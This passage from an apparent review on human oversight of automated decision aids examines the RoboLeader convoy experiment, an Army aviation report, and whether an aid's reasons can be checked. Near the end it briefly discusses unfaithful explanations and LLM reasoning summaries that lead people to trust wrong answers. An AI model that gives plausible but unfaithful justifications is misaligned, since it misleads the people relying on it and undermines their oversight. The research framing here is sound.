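The clearest evidence that reasons can help people catch an aid's mistakes comes from outside the vehicle task. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people supervise a simulated military convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route. Messages from a commander confirmed some and reported that others had cleared.

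As the convoy approached a danger, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour. It made 18 recommendations over three missions, and 6 were wrong because the original route was safe. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their commander.

One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. The percentages in the table are calculated from each group's average number of errors.

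| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice accepted (misuse)** | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| **Correct advice rejected (disuse)** | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| **Right decisions out of 18** | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |

Giving the reason cut misuse by almost two thirds but did not significantly change disuse. The group averages imply a d′ of about 1.4 without a reason and 2.2 with one, though the increase in total correct decisions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

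This is what should happen if reasons make people check advice they would otherwise have accepted blindly. In the earlier worked example, starting to check also reduced misuse a lot and increased disuse a little. But in the vehicle task, reasons usually reduce disuse and leave misuse about the same, which adds to the suspicion that people there use the graph mainly to correct their own sums.

RoboLeader's reasons also made checking simple. Once a participant knew the detour was meant to avoid a bomb, she only had to remember whether the commander had said the bomb was gone.

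The experiment does not support the claim that reasons reduce disuse, because there was hardly any disuse to reduce. Participants who saw no reasons accepted 93 per cent of RoboLeader's correct advice, even though the aid was right only two thirds of the time and they knew it was not completely reliable.

Participants may have accepted detours so readily because the experimenters had told them that each one was at least as safe as the original route. Wright and colleagues treat accepting a needless detour as complacency, the tendency of a person with several tasks to trust automation when she should be monitoring it. The experimenters scored such decisions as wrong. But accepting a detour that can't make the convoy less safe may be a reasonable way to avoid keeping track of every message, and isn't obviously careless.

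They also take quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency. This is doubtful too, since a reason can speed up a decision by making the choice easy. When they accepted wrong advice, participants who saw the reason alone took about 6 seconds and those who saw no reason took about 8, but the group that saw the reason alone made the fewest such mistakes.

Adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues had meant it to make people think about the quality of the information, but they conclude that it created ambiguity and that people responded by deferring to RoboLeader. A participant who learned that a report was six hours old still didn't know whether the danger had passed, and knowing its age gave her nothing to look up.

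Trust ratings were a poor guide to these results. The group that saw only the reason gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, but that rating differed significantly only from that of the group that also saw the report's age. Participants who had learned to spot the program's mistakes may have had good grounds for trusting it less.

In a second experiment, the map also showed possible dangers on the detour. Reasons then had little effect on whether people accepted wrong advice, and differences in people's abilities mattered more. This fits the idea that information helps people less when they already have other evidence, so the large benefit in the first experiment may depend on participants having had little other evidence.

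### Trained operators

Most of these participants were students with a few hours' practice. Experienced operators should be able to check advice faster and more accurately, which makes checking more worthwhile. But they may need the aid's reasons less because they already do well without it, and they may have learned from years with dependable equipment that checks rarely find a problem.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, tune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at once. When their estimated workload became too high, an automated system either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In half the sessions, a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds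 that triggered the system.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and did not significantly affect trust. They recommend hiding such information by default and showing it selectively or on demand. If they are right, designers should be cautious about showing busy pilots more reasons.

But the averages in the same report don't fit the conclusion well. On a standard workload questionnaire, the aviators' average rating was 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. Their average scores were higher with the panel for both multitasking efficiency (about 0.80 compared with 0.63) and anticipating what would happen next (0.63 compared with 0.29), although the text says they did better on both without it. One of the scales may be reversed, or the table may contain a mistake, so the report is weak evidence either way until someone clears this up.

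It also studied a different problem, because the panel explained why the system would take over a task and the aviators did not have to decide whether a recommendation was correct. They were expert flyers but new to this simulation, in which they needed only 60 per cent on each task to finish training. The instructor pilots who used McGuirl and Sarter's icing aid are closer to the case in question, but they saw confidence ratings, not reasons. It is still unclear how far the results from students apply to experienced operators.

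### Whether the reasons can be checked

An operator who is willing to check an aid's reasons still needs reasons that she can check. In the vehicle task she can check them because the map shows the facts that the Recommender is supposed to use, and the graph shows the calculation that led to its advice. Many real aids lack one or both of these displays.

Fok and Weld's work on verification mainly concerns whether operators can check what an aid tells them. Suppose an aid recommends vehicle 1 because a distant sensor has detected fog on vehicle 2's route. The operator knows the aid's reason, but without access to the sensor she can't tell whether it is true.

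The second feature is faithfulness, a term from research on AI explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. If the Recommender chose vehicles by some hidden rule and then drew a graph to justify its choice, the graph might look just like the real one, but it would not show how the Recommender reached its advice.

This would not always matter. If the graph includes every relevant factor with the right amount, and Plan A comes out ahead on the sums, then Plan A is the right choice no matter how or why the Recommender chose it.

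Few real decisions allow such a complete check. A report of a possible roadside bomb is a good reason for a detour, but it doesn't prove the detour is right. The operator has to assume that when the aid's advice is wrong, its reasons will tend to look wrong too. That is plausible if the same process produces both the advice and the reasons. But if a separate process makes any advice sound sensible, bad advice may look as well supported as good advice.

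Suppose, changing one of the earlier figures, that unfaithful reasons let the operator find a fault in only 20 per cent of wrong recommendations, instead of 80, while she still finds a fault in 10 per cent of correct ones. If the aid is 65 per cent reliable, finding no fault raises the probability that its advice is correct to only 68 per cent, instead of 89. Acting on the check improves her accuracy by half a percentage point, instead of 21.5. She would be right to skip the check unless it took almost no time or effort.

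Large language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Someone who can't solve a problem herself may read such an argument carefully and still not know enough to test it. That may be why summaries of a model's reasoning misled people who couldn't solve the problems themselves in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

A designer can find out in advance whether an aid's reasons are worth checking. She can give careful reviewers plenty of time to examine the reasons for recommendations she knows to be right or wrong, and count how often they find a fault in each group. If they find faults about equally often in both, the reasons don't help tell good advice from bad, however closely operators read them. If the reviewers can tell the difference but operators at work cannot, the reasons are useful, and the designer should look at how much time and effort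 it takes to check them.
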